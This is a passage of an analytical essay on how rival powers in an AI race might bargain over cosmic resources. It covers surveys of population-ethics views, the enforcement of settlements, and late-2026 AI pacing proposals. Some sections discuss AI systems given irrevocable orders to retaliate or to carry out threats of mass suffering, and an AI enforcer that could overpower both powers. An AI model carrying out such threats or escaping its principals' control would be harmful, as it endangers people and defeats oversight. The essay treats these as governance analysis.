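The reply assumes that the best outcome is worth the same in both scenarios. MacAskill thinks he would care less about cosmic resources if nobody converged, which would strengthen the reply, but he and Moorhouse call this reason much more debatable. They also acknowledge in a footnote that the reply fails for anyone who is already extremely powerful. If nobody converged, a government that could raise its chance of winning everything from 50% to 60% would gain a tenth of the total value. In the other scenario, making survival certain would add only 2% of the total value, and matching the government's gain by improving the future would require raising the future's expected quality from 10% to 22.5%.

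An individual donor or researcher may find the calculation persuasive, but it gives the powers in a race much less reason to hold back. Persuading them requires the argument from survival, which applies even when the overlap is zero. Low overlap removes one reason to compromise, but it does not make a more dangerous race worthwhile.

### How to measure overlap

Existing surveys give only a rough indication. The World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, finds that societies tend to become more secular and to put more weight on self-expression as they industrialise. But Jackson and Medvedev, in a 2024 study that Forethought cites without having checked, found a growing gap over 40 years between Western countries and the rest of the world on questions such as divorce and homosexuality. Both results concern life on Earth today, so they reveal little about what people would do with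 a billion galaxies.

Researchers could survey people's views on overlap by asking them to choose between a certain victory for a rival and a gamble that ends in either their own side's victory or extinction. The answers would show how governments or voters might bargain, even if people would change their answers on reflection. To separate overlap from patriotism, researchers could describe what each winner would do with its resources without naming the country.

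Convergence is harder to test, but some experiments are possible now. Groups from rival countries could study the same moral questions for months, with the same evidence and with AI advisers built in different places, while researchers recorded whether their views moved closer together. The researchers would need to check that participants had not just become more polite, and to ask about unfamiliar choices where shared habits give little guidance, such as which kinds of digital minds to create. Researchers could also take people with similar views through the same arguments in different orders. If the order changed their conclusions, that would count against the hope that reflection would lead two rival powers to the same future.

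## How common linear moral values are, and whether they will spread

Linear valuers can buy distant galaxies cheaply from people who have little use for them, so each linear valuer does better when there are fewer of them. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a total utilitarian, everyone starts with an equal claim on the galaxies, and satiable people sell the claims they don't need. Everyone with linear wants of any kind, not just total utilitarians, would buy those claims, and each group of buyers would get galaxies in proportion to its numbers.

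| People with linear wants of any kind | Utilitarians' share of the galaxies after trade |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (only the utilitarians) | nearly all |
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% |
| everyone | 0.1% |

In the last row of the table, nobody sells cheaply, so the utilitarians keep only what they started with. How common linear values are also matters in a race between governments, because a government that answers to satiable citizens has a reason to accept a modest guaranteed share.

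### Judgements about extinction

Psychologists have come closest to measuring linear values by studying what people think about human extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment from Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. The first difference involves more deaths, but only the second includes the loss of humanity's future, so people who choose the second judge extinction uniquely bad.

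Each of the 1,251 British participants saw one of five versions. One replaced humans with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, a very long utopia would follow if humanity survived. Schubert and his co-authors repeated the study with 855 Americans, and used two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share who judged extinction uniquely bad.

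| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

A total utilitarian who expects a long and happy future has to judge extinction uniquely bad, so the first row suggests that few members of the public reason this way without prompting. The last row is much weaker evidence that most people would do so after prompting. In the utopia version, humanity recovers only to its original size after the catastrophe, so someone who would be content with one happy planet forever and sees no value in adding a second also has good reason to judge extinction uniquely bad.

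Apart from the American and student samples, there seem to be no replications of this comparison. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked simpler questions in the United States and China. Across their three surveys, 66% to 70% of people said that extinction in the next century would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. The priority people gave to preventing extinction depended on the question. In one American survey, 63% agreed that it should be society's very highest priority, but when another American sample ranked eight issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

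Coleman and colleagues also tested whether people scale their concern to the number of lives at stake. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become the top priority. The median answer was 20%, but 9.5% among people who had first considered a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Someone who weighed risks purely by the number of deaths would give a far lower figure. Even if they would make saving the city the top priority only when its destruction was certain, they would give the same priority to saving 8 billion people at a probability of about one in 8,000. In a further experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value had no effect on the priority people gave to preventing extinction.

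### Adding happy people

People can judge extinction bad and still think that extra people add nothing. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) examined this more directly in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral. They rated adding one extremely happy person 5.1 on average, and adding one extremely unhappy person 3.1, on a scale where 1 meant much worse, 4 equally good and 7 much better. On average, then, they rejected the person-affecting idea that creating happy people is neutral.

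Participants preferred populations with more total welfare, but they also preferred populations with a higher average, so they were not consistent totalists. Some of their judgements even favoured adding suffering people to a miserable world, as long as the newcomers raised the average. Prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for a higher total.

People also depart from simple addition in ways that matter less for bargaining over galaxies. When Caviola and colleagues stipulated that happiness and suffering were equally intense, participants still thought that about 62% of a population had to be happy for its existence to be worthwhile, although the most common answer was 51%. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) reports a median inequality aversion of 0.48 in a representative British sample, on a scale where 0 means adding up well-being and 1 means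 adding up its logarithm. At that level, a small gain for one person counts about 72% as much as the same gain for someone with half their well-being. Someone who weighs lives in either way can still think that two galaxies with the same mixture of lives are worth twice as much as one.

Averages from such studies can't show how many people are linear valuers, because the same result could arise if half the participants cared only about total welfare and half only about average welfare, or if everyone cared a little about both. Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, designed an experiment that can distinguish these cases. Participants allocate scarce resources that determine both the existence of two groups and their quality of life. A statistical model then estimates how much weight each participant gives to average and total welfare, allowing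 for careless answers.

The evidence is still thin. Reinstein, summarizing two reviewers' evaluations, called the nine experiments "a strong start" but thought it would take more work to form a reasonably confident view of the public's intuitions. One reviewer doubted that studies of this kind can be very meaningful.

### From a million people to billions of galaxies

Even with perfect data on these questions, we would learn little about how people value galaxies, because a curve that eventually levels off can look straight at first. Suppose someone's valuation follows the exponential curve used earlier for bounded value and bends at a scale of a trillion good lives. A second million lives would then be worth 99.9999% as much to them as the first. No survey question about millions of lives could distinguish this person from a linear valuer. Yet at 10 billion people per star, a trillion lives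 would need only 100 stars, so this person would be extremely easy to satisfy in a negotiation over the universe.

Answers that look non-linear are also hard to interpret. Caviola and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which people would pay roughly the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. This is a standard example of scope insensitivity, the tendency to neglect a problem's size. But the effect appears when people consider each number separately, and it may reflect a mental picture of a few birds more than a judgement that the additional 198,000 hardly matter.

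Concerns about life on Earth can also distort answers. In surveys by the economist Spears, which the same paper summarises, 46% of people thought a population of many more than 10 billion excellent lives was better than one of 10 billion. When the lives were merely good, 35% preferred the larger population. Some participants mentioned overpopulation, a concern that doesn't apply to settling an empty galaxy.

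Researchers could avoid some of these problems by adapting Parfit's format. They could ask whether the difference between an empty universe and one flourishing galaxy is greater or smaller than the difference between one flourishing galaxy and three. A linear valuer would say the second difference is greater, and a satiable person would say the first. Since neither option involves chance, dislike of risk could not affect the answer. People might still struggle to imagine a galaxy, but they would be comparing the right quantities.

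Philosophers have more practice with such questions, but the largest survey of their views didn't ask about population ethics. Bourget and Chalmers, in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, targeted 7,685 philosophers in late 2020. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,785 responded, and 31% of those who answered the question on normative ethics accepted or leaned towards consequentialism (21% chose only that view). The share with linear values could be higher or lower, because some consequentialists are average utilitarians or hold person-affecting views, and someone who believes in strict moral constraints may still think that twice as many good lives are twice as good.

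### What more reflection might do

Several of these results suggest that linear views would spread if people thought harder. In both the British and the American samples, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad. Caviola and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people preferred saving 225 out of 300 lives to saving 230 out of 900, but this preference faded when they reflected. Advanced AI could greatly extend this kind of correction. Forethought imagines each person running billions of simulated reflections, some lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

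But correcting errors about numbers removes only one obstacle to linear views. Someone can understand that 230 is more than 225 and still think that a billion copies of the same civilisation add little to the first. People who have thought about the subject for years have argued for valuing variety, or for a limit on value. 86% of people focused on existential risk judged extinction uniquely bad, but they may have chosen that cause because they already held this view.

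People might also ignore the conclusions they would reach on reflection, like the person buying a birthday present. Even a patient explanation might fail if the argument takes millions of years of thought to appreciate. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

### What people want once they are rich

Linear wants could become more common as people get richer, even if nobody changed their mind about ethics. Forethought describes people whose utility is the sum of what they get from personal consumption, which has diminishing returns, and from altruistic spending, which does not. While they are poor, they spend everything on themselves. Once an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them than an extra dollar of giving, they give away any further money.

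This pattern changes how such people bargain. Suppose a power gets 100 × ln(x) units of utility from spending x units of resources on itself, and one unit of utility from each unit it spends on a linear aim. It spends the first 100 units on itself and the rest on the linear aim. If it faces an even chance of getting 20 units or 1, it never reaches the linear aim, so it would accept as little as 4.5 units for certain, or about 22% of the 20 units, as a purely logarithmic power would. If the larger prize is 10,000 units instead, the logarithmic power would accept 1% of it, while this one would demand at least 48%. A linear preference too weak to show in anyone's behaviour today could therefore dominate a negotiation over the universe's resources.

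People who value resources linearly need not be altruistic. Some might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more copies of themselves. Others might collect galaxies, build shrines to themselves, or compete to own a larger work of art than a rival. Bostrom also remarks that technology might one day turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, which could give people self-interested reasons to want more resources.

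Bostrom's point makes it likely that people will want far more than they can use now, but not that they will want galaxies. By Bostrom's estimates, a computer powered by one star could do the work of 10²⁵ human brains. If 10 billion people each took a whole star, they would use about a trillionth of the stars within reach. Only someone who still wanted more after getting the equivalent of 10²⁵ brains would compete seriously with a total utilitarian for the rest. Many people may not even want to live forever or become digital copies. In the philosophers' survey, 45% said they would choose immortality and 41% said they would not, and only 27% thought that a person would survive having their brain replaced by a digital copy.

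Giving by today's billionaires offers limited support for the idea that people become more altruistic as they get richer. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. They reinvest most of their income, so giving is a larger share of what they spend, perhaps 20% to 50%, and they could still give away the reinvested money later. Billionaires are also unrepresentative, since people who care about accumulating money are more likely to become billionaires.

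Family size is another reason for doubt. As countries have grown richer, families have become much smaller, which a total utilitarian has some reason to regret. Forethought calculates that if the American fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman, the country would now have more than a billion people.

### Whether patience would win

People who do not discount the future have a reason to save more than others do, so their share of the world's wealth could grow even if they persuade no one. They might also have more children. If linear altruists owned 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grew 1% a year faster than everyone else's, they would own half of all wealth after about 460 years but only 1.1% after ten. Forethought makes the general objection that if people make the most important decisions soon, and those decisions last, patient people will not have had time to gain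 much from their patience.

Trade could be much faster. Someone who discounts at 1% a year should be willing to sell a claim on resources a thousand years from now for about 1/21,000 of the same amount today. A patient buyer could acquire a large part of the distant future's resources in a single round of bargaining, as long as few other patient buyers bid against them.

Saving and trade favour patient people, whatever their goals. A dynasty that wants its monuments to outlast all others can be as patient as a utilitarian. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, doubt that longtermist values will become permanent while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them. They think permanence would require moral enhancement, which means changing human motivation itself. Their argument counts against the spread of altruistic linear values, but not against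 the spread of selfish ones.

### One in N, or ten in N

Altruistic linear valuers therefore have to hope that their own view spreads faster than other linear wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, roughly guess that if 1 in N people are altruists when the bargaining takes place, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. They expect altruists to be over-represented because cosmic-scale values are rare today and unusually common among altruistic people. But reflection and wealth could also give many other people linear wants, so they do not expect a larger advantage.

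If the altruists all have linear preferences, the guess implies that about a tenth of humanity does. This matches the third row of the table at the start of the section, where altruists are one person in 1,000 and end up with 1% of the galaxies, or about 200 million. If only one person in a million is an altruist (about 8,000 people today), they would get 200,000 galaxies, which is ten times their proportional share but only a hundred-thousandth of all galaxies.

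The guess depends heavily on how many people develop unlimited selfish or ideological wants. If half of humanity did, trade would only double the altruists' share. If one person in 100 did and altruists were much rarer than that, trade would multiply their share by about 100. These figures also assume that altruists agree on what the best life is. If they were split into ten equal groups with different ideas of it, each group would get a tenth of the altruists' galaxies and might see little value in what the other nine did with theirs.

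## Whether settlements can be made in time and kept

Two rivals can agree that a settlement is better than a race and still race, because they bargain too late or because neither believes the other will keep its word.

### What waiting costs

In the 10,000-unit race, a logarithmic power with a chance p of winning needs 10^(4p) units to settle, and its logarithmic rival needs 10^(4(1−p)). The gain from a deal is whatever remains after both have their minimum:

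10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)).

Forethought calculates that this is 98% of the total when p is 0.5, 60% when p is 0.9, 37% when p is 0.95 and about 9% when p is 0.99. The share falls by 38 percentage points as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and by about another 51 as p rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

As the race goes on, both powers learn who is ahead. They cannot predict which way the news will go, since a power that expected its chances to rise would already have raised its estimate. Suppose the odds are even today, but next year p will turn out to be either 10% or 90%. A deal today leaves 9,800 units to bargain over, and a deal next year leaves about 6,000 in either case. Waiting for news lowers the expected gain from a deal whatever the current odds, because the formula's curve bends downwards everywhere. A change in p that increases the gain therefore adds less than an equal change in the other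 direction takes away.

A leader may still prefer to wait for news, but its rival may be able to offer it enough to settle now. Suppose p is 80%, news will soon move it to 65% or 95%, and the powers always divide the gain evenly. The leader would get about 5,790 units today, or either 5,190 or 8,150 after the news. A logarithmic power values that gamble the same as a certain 6,500, so the leader would rather wait. The rival would get 4,210 today, but waiting is worth only about 2,980 to it. It can therefore offer the leader 6,700 units now and keep 3,300, which both prefer to waiting.

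More generally, whatever shares two cautious powers expect to negotiate later, each would rather be guaranteed its average share now. Two linear powers have no such reason to hurry, because in a safe race no deal would benefit both of them, whatever their odds of winning.

When racing is dangerous, the danger gives linear powers a deadline for settling. In the worked case, with a 20% risk of extinction in a race and 10% under a settlement, they had 11% of the total to bargain over. If both risks are spread evenly over the period and the powers race through half of it before they negotiate, only about 6% is left to bargain over. They can wait to find out who is winning, but they have to settle before the most dangerous part of the race is over.

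### Why a winner would break its word

A government that breaks a treaty usually risks sanctions and a bad reputation, but these matter little if breaking the treaty lets it take nearly everything. Forethought regards this as the central obstacle to a deal between great powers, since no stronger authority exists to enforce the deal.

Suppose a power has a guaranteed share but could instead try to seize all 10,000 units, and would get 1 unit if it failed. The table gives the smallest chance of failure that would deter it.

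| Guaranteed share | Deters a logarithmic power | Deters a linear power |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 25% | 90% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |

In every row, a linear power is harder to deter than a logarithmic one. If success were certain, breaking an even split would double the value a linear power gets. A logarithmic power would gain only 7.5% of the difference in value between losing and winning. National pride in keeping promises, or a modest penalty, might outweigh that gain. The last two rows also show a risk of lopsided deals, since a weak power that accepts 10% and later gains a large lead has more reason to break the agreement than one that accepted half.

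Overlap between two powers' values reduces the temptation to break a settlement. If a power that values resources linearly holds half the universe and thinks its rival's galaxies are worth 80% as much as its own, seizing the other half adds only a tenth of the value it would get from controlling everything.

Fear of a later breach can stop powers from signing a deal. With even odds of winning the race and the risks from the worked case, a linear power accepts an even split only if it is at least 89% sure that its share is safe. A logarithmic power would accept the same split at 54%, even if the race carried no risk of extinction. These figures assume that a cheated power loses almost everything. If a breach instead restarted the race at the old odds, trying the settlement first could be worthwhile even if it would probably fail.

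### Making a deal hold

Parties can avoid a single decisive betrayal by splitting their agreement into a long series of small agreements. Forethought describes two powers that grow in proportion and watch each other, each retaliating if the other grows too fast. This works if each can observe the other's capabilities, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The SALT and START nuclear treaties relied on similar monitoring by satellite and on-site inspection.

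Longtermists' patience helps sustain such an arrangement only while every breach is small. If one breach could win the galaxies permanently, a patient linear valuer would count billions of years of additional value as part of the reward. Such a breach is more likely because a power might amass the key technologies in secret.

Rivals could make a breakaway harder by staying vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences for this reason. In AI, each side could keep a means of disabling the other's systems, so that a power would need a much larger lead to gain from breaking the agreement. Forethought cites "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and co-authors, as a version of this. To protect an even split between linear powers, the disabling attack would have to work at least half the time against a power otherwise certain to win.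 The means of attack would also have to survive the rival's attempts to remove it, and a power planning a breach could use its own to strike first.

A more modest deal might cover only the resources that will be useful in the next 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again before it expires. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought points out that whoever is stronger at the next negotiation will demand better terms, so the rivals may race to become stronger before then.

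Renegotiation removes much of the insurance that makes an early deal attractive to cautious powers. Linear powers do not value this insurance, so they lose less from short agreements, provided each one keeps the danger down. But 20 years of resources from around the Sun are a negligible part of what linear powers care about, so dividing those resources does little to discourage a race for the galaxies.

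AI could also let governments make more binding commitments. A power might give an AI system authority to retaliate against breaches even when retaliation no longer served the power's interests. Forethought compares this to "Dead Hand", a mechanism for nuclear retaliation, but expects AI to match the response to the size of the breach. A power could also install a system that damages its own assets if it breaks the deal. The rival would then have to verify that the system works as its owner claims, which may be as hard as monitoring the owner directly. To deter a linear power from seizing the other half of the universe, the system also has to threaten a loss on the same scale, so a 1% chance of carrying out the punishment by mistake would be a very large expected loss.

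The most ambitious remedy is for both sides to build an enforcer together. Forethought imagines an impartial military, run by AI systems bound to the treaty, that is strong enough to stop either power. Human enforcers of this kind have never been feasible, partly because political actors would have such a strong incentive to capture one. Jointly designed AI systems might be easier to inspect and harder to corrupt. They would also need the right goals from the start, since an enforcer strong enough to restrain both powers could overpower them.

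Gradual merging could reach the same end less dramatically. Early members of the European Union combined their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, explicitly to make war less thinkable. Goldstein and Salib (2025), whom Forethought cites, propose that rival powers develop frontier AI together. This would remove the race, at least while neither side could leave with the technology.

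Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some combination of these methods could work, but worries that they may seem too strange to the officials who would have to trust them. That worry seems right for an early deal, when the timing argument is strongest but the enforcement technology has hardly been tried.

### Threats

Commitment devices that make promises believable can do the same for threats. A power could give an AI system irrevocable orders to fill some of its galaxies with suffering minds unless a rival hands over part of its share. The power could make this threat without wanting the suffering, as long as it knew that the rival finds it terrible.

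Suppose the threat covers 1% of all resources, and the victim thinks that a galaxy of misery is 100 times as bad as a galaxy of happy lives is good. If the victim sees a 10% chance that the system will carry out its orders, the expected harm equals a tenth of the value of the best future. A victim with linear values would give up to a tenth of the universe to remove that risk.

Others have little reason to threaten a power known never to give in. But the other side may doubt the policy, or may have issued its orders before learning of it, and then the system carries out the threat. The table shows how much value would be lost on several moral views if executed threats used 1% of all resources and the other 99% went to whatever each view values most.

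| Moral view | Share of the best future's value lost |
|---|---|
| Value is linear, and nothing is worse than an empty galaxy | 1% |
| Value is linear, and misery is as bad as bliss is good | 2% |
| Value is linear, and misery is 100 times as bad as bliss is good | 101% |
| A little good is enough, but harm is linear, and a universe of misery is 10 times as bad as the best future is good | 10% |
| Good and bad each reach an equal limit early and count separately | almost all |
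| Bad is subtracted from good, then an early limit applies | almost nothing |

Rare threats are worst for views that give misery much more weight than happiness, or that let a small amount of bad cancel the good of an entire universe. A classical utilitarian who weighs bliss and misery equally loses only 2%, so rare threats are a much smaller problem for them than extinction. On the third view in the table, the future as a whole becomes worse than extinction, even though 99% of the galaxies contain happy people.

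For a power with that third view, threats could make a settlement worse than a race. Suppose an even split carries a 10% risk of extinction, and the rival uses 1% of all resources, taken from its own half, to carry out threats. The split is then worth 0.9 × (0.5 − 1), or −0.45. An even race with a 20% risk of extinction is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, if whoever wins has no one left to threaten or be threatened by. If both sides could enforce a ban on such threats, the power would accept a settlement that gave it as little as about 44% of the galaxies.

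A ban would have to cover what happens inside computers in distant galaxies, which inspectors might take millions of years to reach. It may therefore have to bind the settling machines before they leave for those galaxies.

### Agreeing before people have reflected

Rivals who hurry to settle while the odds are uncertain do so before they have had time to think about what they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists early, irreversible decisions among the obstacles that could rule out a mostly great future, even if later generations wanted one.

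People might agree to terms that they would regret if they were wiser, because the terms were foolish given what they could have known at the time, not just because they lost the bet. Many societies prevent children from signing long-term employment contracts for this reason. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A similar sale of claims on galaxies might be harder to recover from, because human labour may no longer earn enough to buy anything back.

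Forethought considers several safeguards:

- Only people who can show that they understand a deal may enter it. Any such test would be controversial, as the tests for consent to euthanasia already are.
- A court, or a future AI model that the parties choose in advance, may cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when they made it.
- Nobody may commit more than a fixed part of their future resources, such as 10%.
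- Deals may settle who owns resources, but not what the owners do with them, and separate rules may prohibit harmful uses.

These safeguards fit private deals better than a treaty between great powers. A 10% cap protects people who do not yet know that they will come to value resources linearly, because they can lose at most a tenth of what they might later want. But it would leave two governments free to fight over the other 90%. A power to cancel unwise agreements would also give a government that has pulled ahead a respectable excuse to leave the treaty. It could say that it had misjudged the terms, and its rival would find it hard to tell whether it meant this or was leaving because its odds had improved.

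Private deals also have an enforcement problem, even though courts exist. If governments auction stars, the parties to a deal can put today's money in escrow, and whoever wins the deal can use it to bid. But if governments give every citizen an equal claim, most of the wealth at stake does not exist yet, and courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce the sale of income expected from a contract that nobody has made. Whether linear valuers can sell insurance to cautious people may therefore depend on how governments distribute space.

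Forethought favours allowing a few of the most promising deals first, and is most enthusiastic about power-sharing between states. A linear valuer who is confident about their own values has less reason to hurry, and can accept a temporary agreement on safety now and leave the permanent division of the galaxies until people have thought about it longer.

### Agreements and proposals in late 2026

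Governments have taken small steps so far. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). An incident channel could help each side tell an accident from an attack, an ability that any system of mutual monitoring would need.

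Days later, President Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed an accord on internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight. Basu (2026) summarised the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

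The companies have proposed going further. In September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), a plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

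On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to make later models more capable. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself, and it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called that delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

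On the same day, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they want laboratories to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

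The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long a delay Anthropic's measures would cause. The table gives the median delays from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The first two rows assume that the waiting period applies throughout the takeoff, when AI rapidly accelerates its own development.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
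|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

For the six-week training delay, Lifland gives a single estimate of two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, and thinks it is slightly too low.

These measures all affect how fast or how carefully companies build AI, or how capable it becomes, but none guarantees the loser of the race a share of future resources. If two powers value resources logarithmically and are equally likely to win, a speed limit alone leaves most of the possible gain unrealized, because each could still lose nearly everything.

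If a speed limit made the race as safe as a settlement would and left each side's odds of winning unchanged, it would give two powers that value resources linearly the full benefit of a settlement. Even if the odds shifted, the weaker side in the worked case would gain from the limit as long as its chance of winning stayed above about 36%. The current proposals are therefore closer to what linear valuers need from each other than to the insurance that cautious powers would want.

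Whether China would accept a speed limit depends partly on how the limit would affect its chance of winning. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping controls on exports to it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also supports three bills as part of an effort to restrain China in other ways. Such restrictions reduce China's chance of winning whether or not it cooperates, so they do not by themselves make a speed limit a bad deal for it. A limit would be a bad deal if it froze China's position while American companies kept improving in secret, and China would need some way to rule this out.

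Amodei and Lifland disagree about how far AI development should wait for such an agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an international deal is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. Under its proposal, the United States would resume slowly if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

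Either plan needs a way to check what laboratories are doing. Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key step in making commitments verifiable and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with the evaluators. A treaty with China would require inspectors whom both governments trust and who have similar access to laboratories in both countries.
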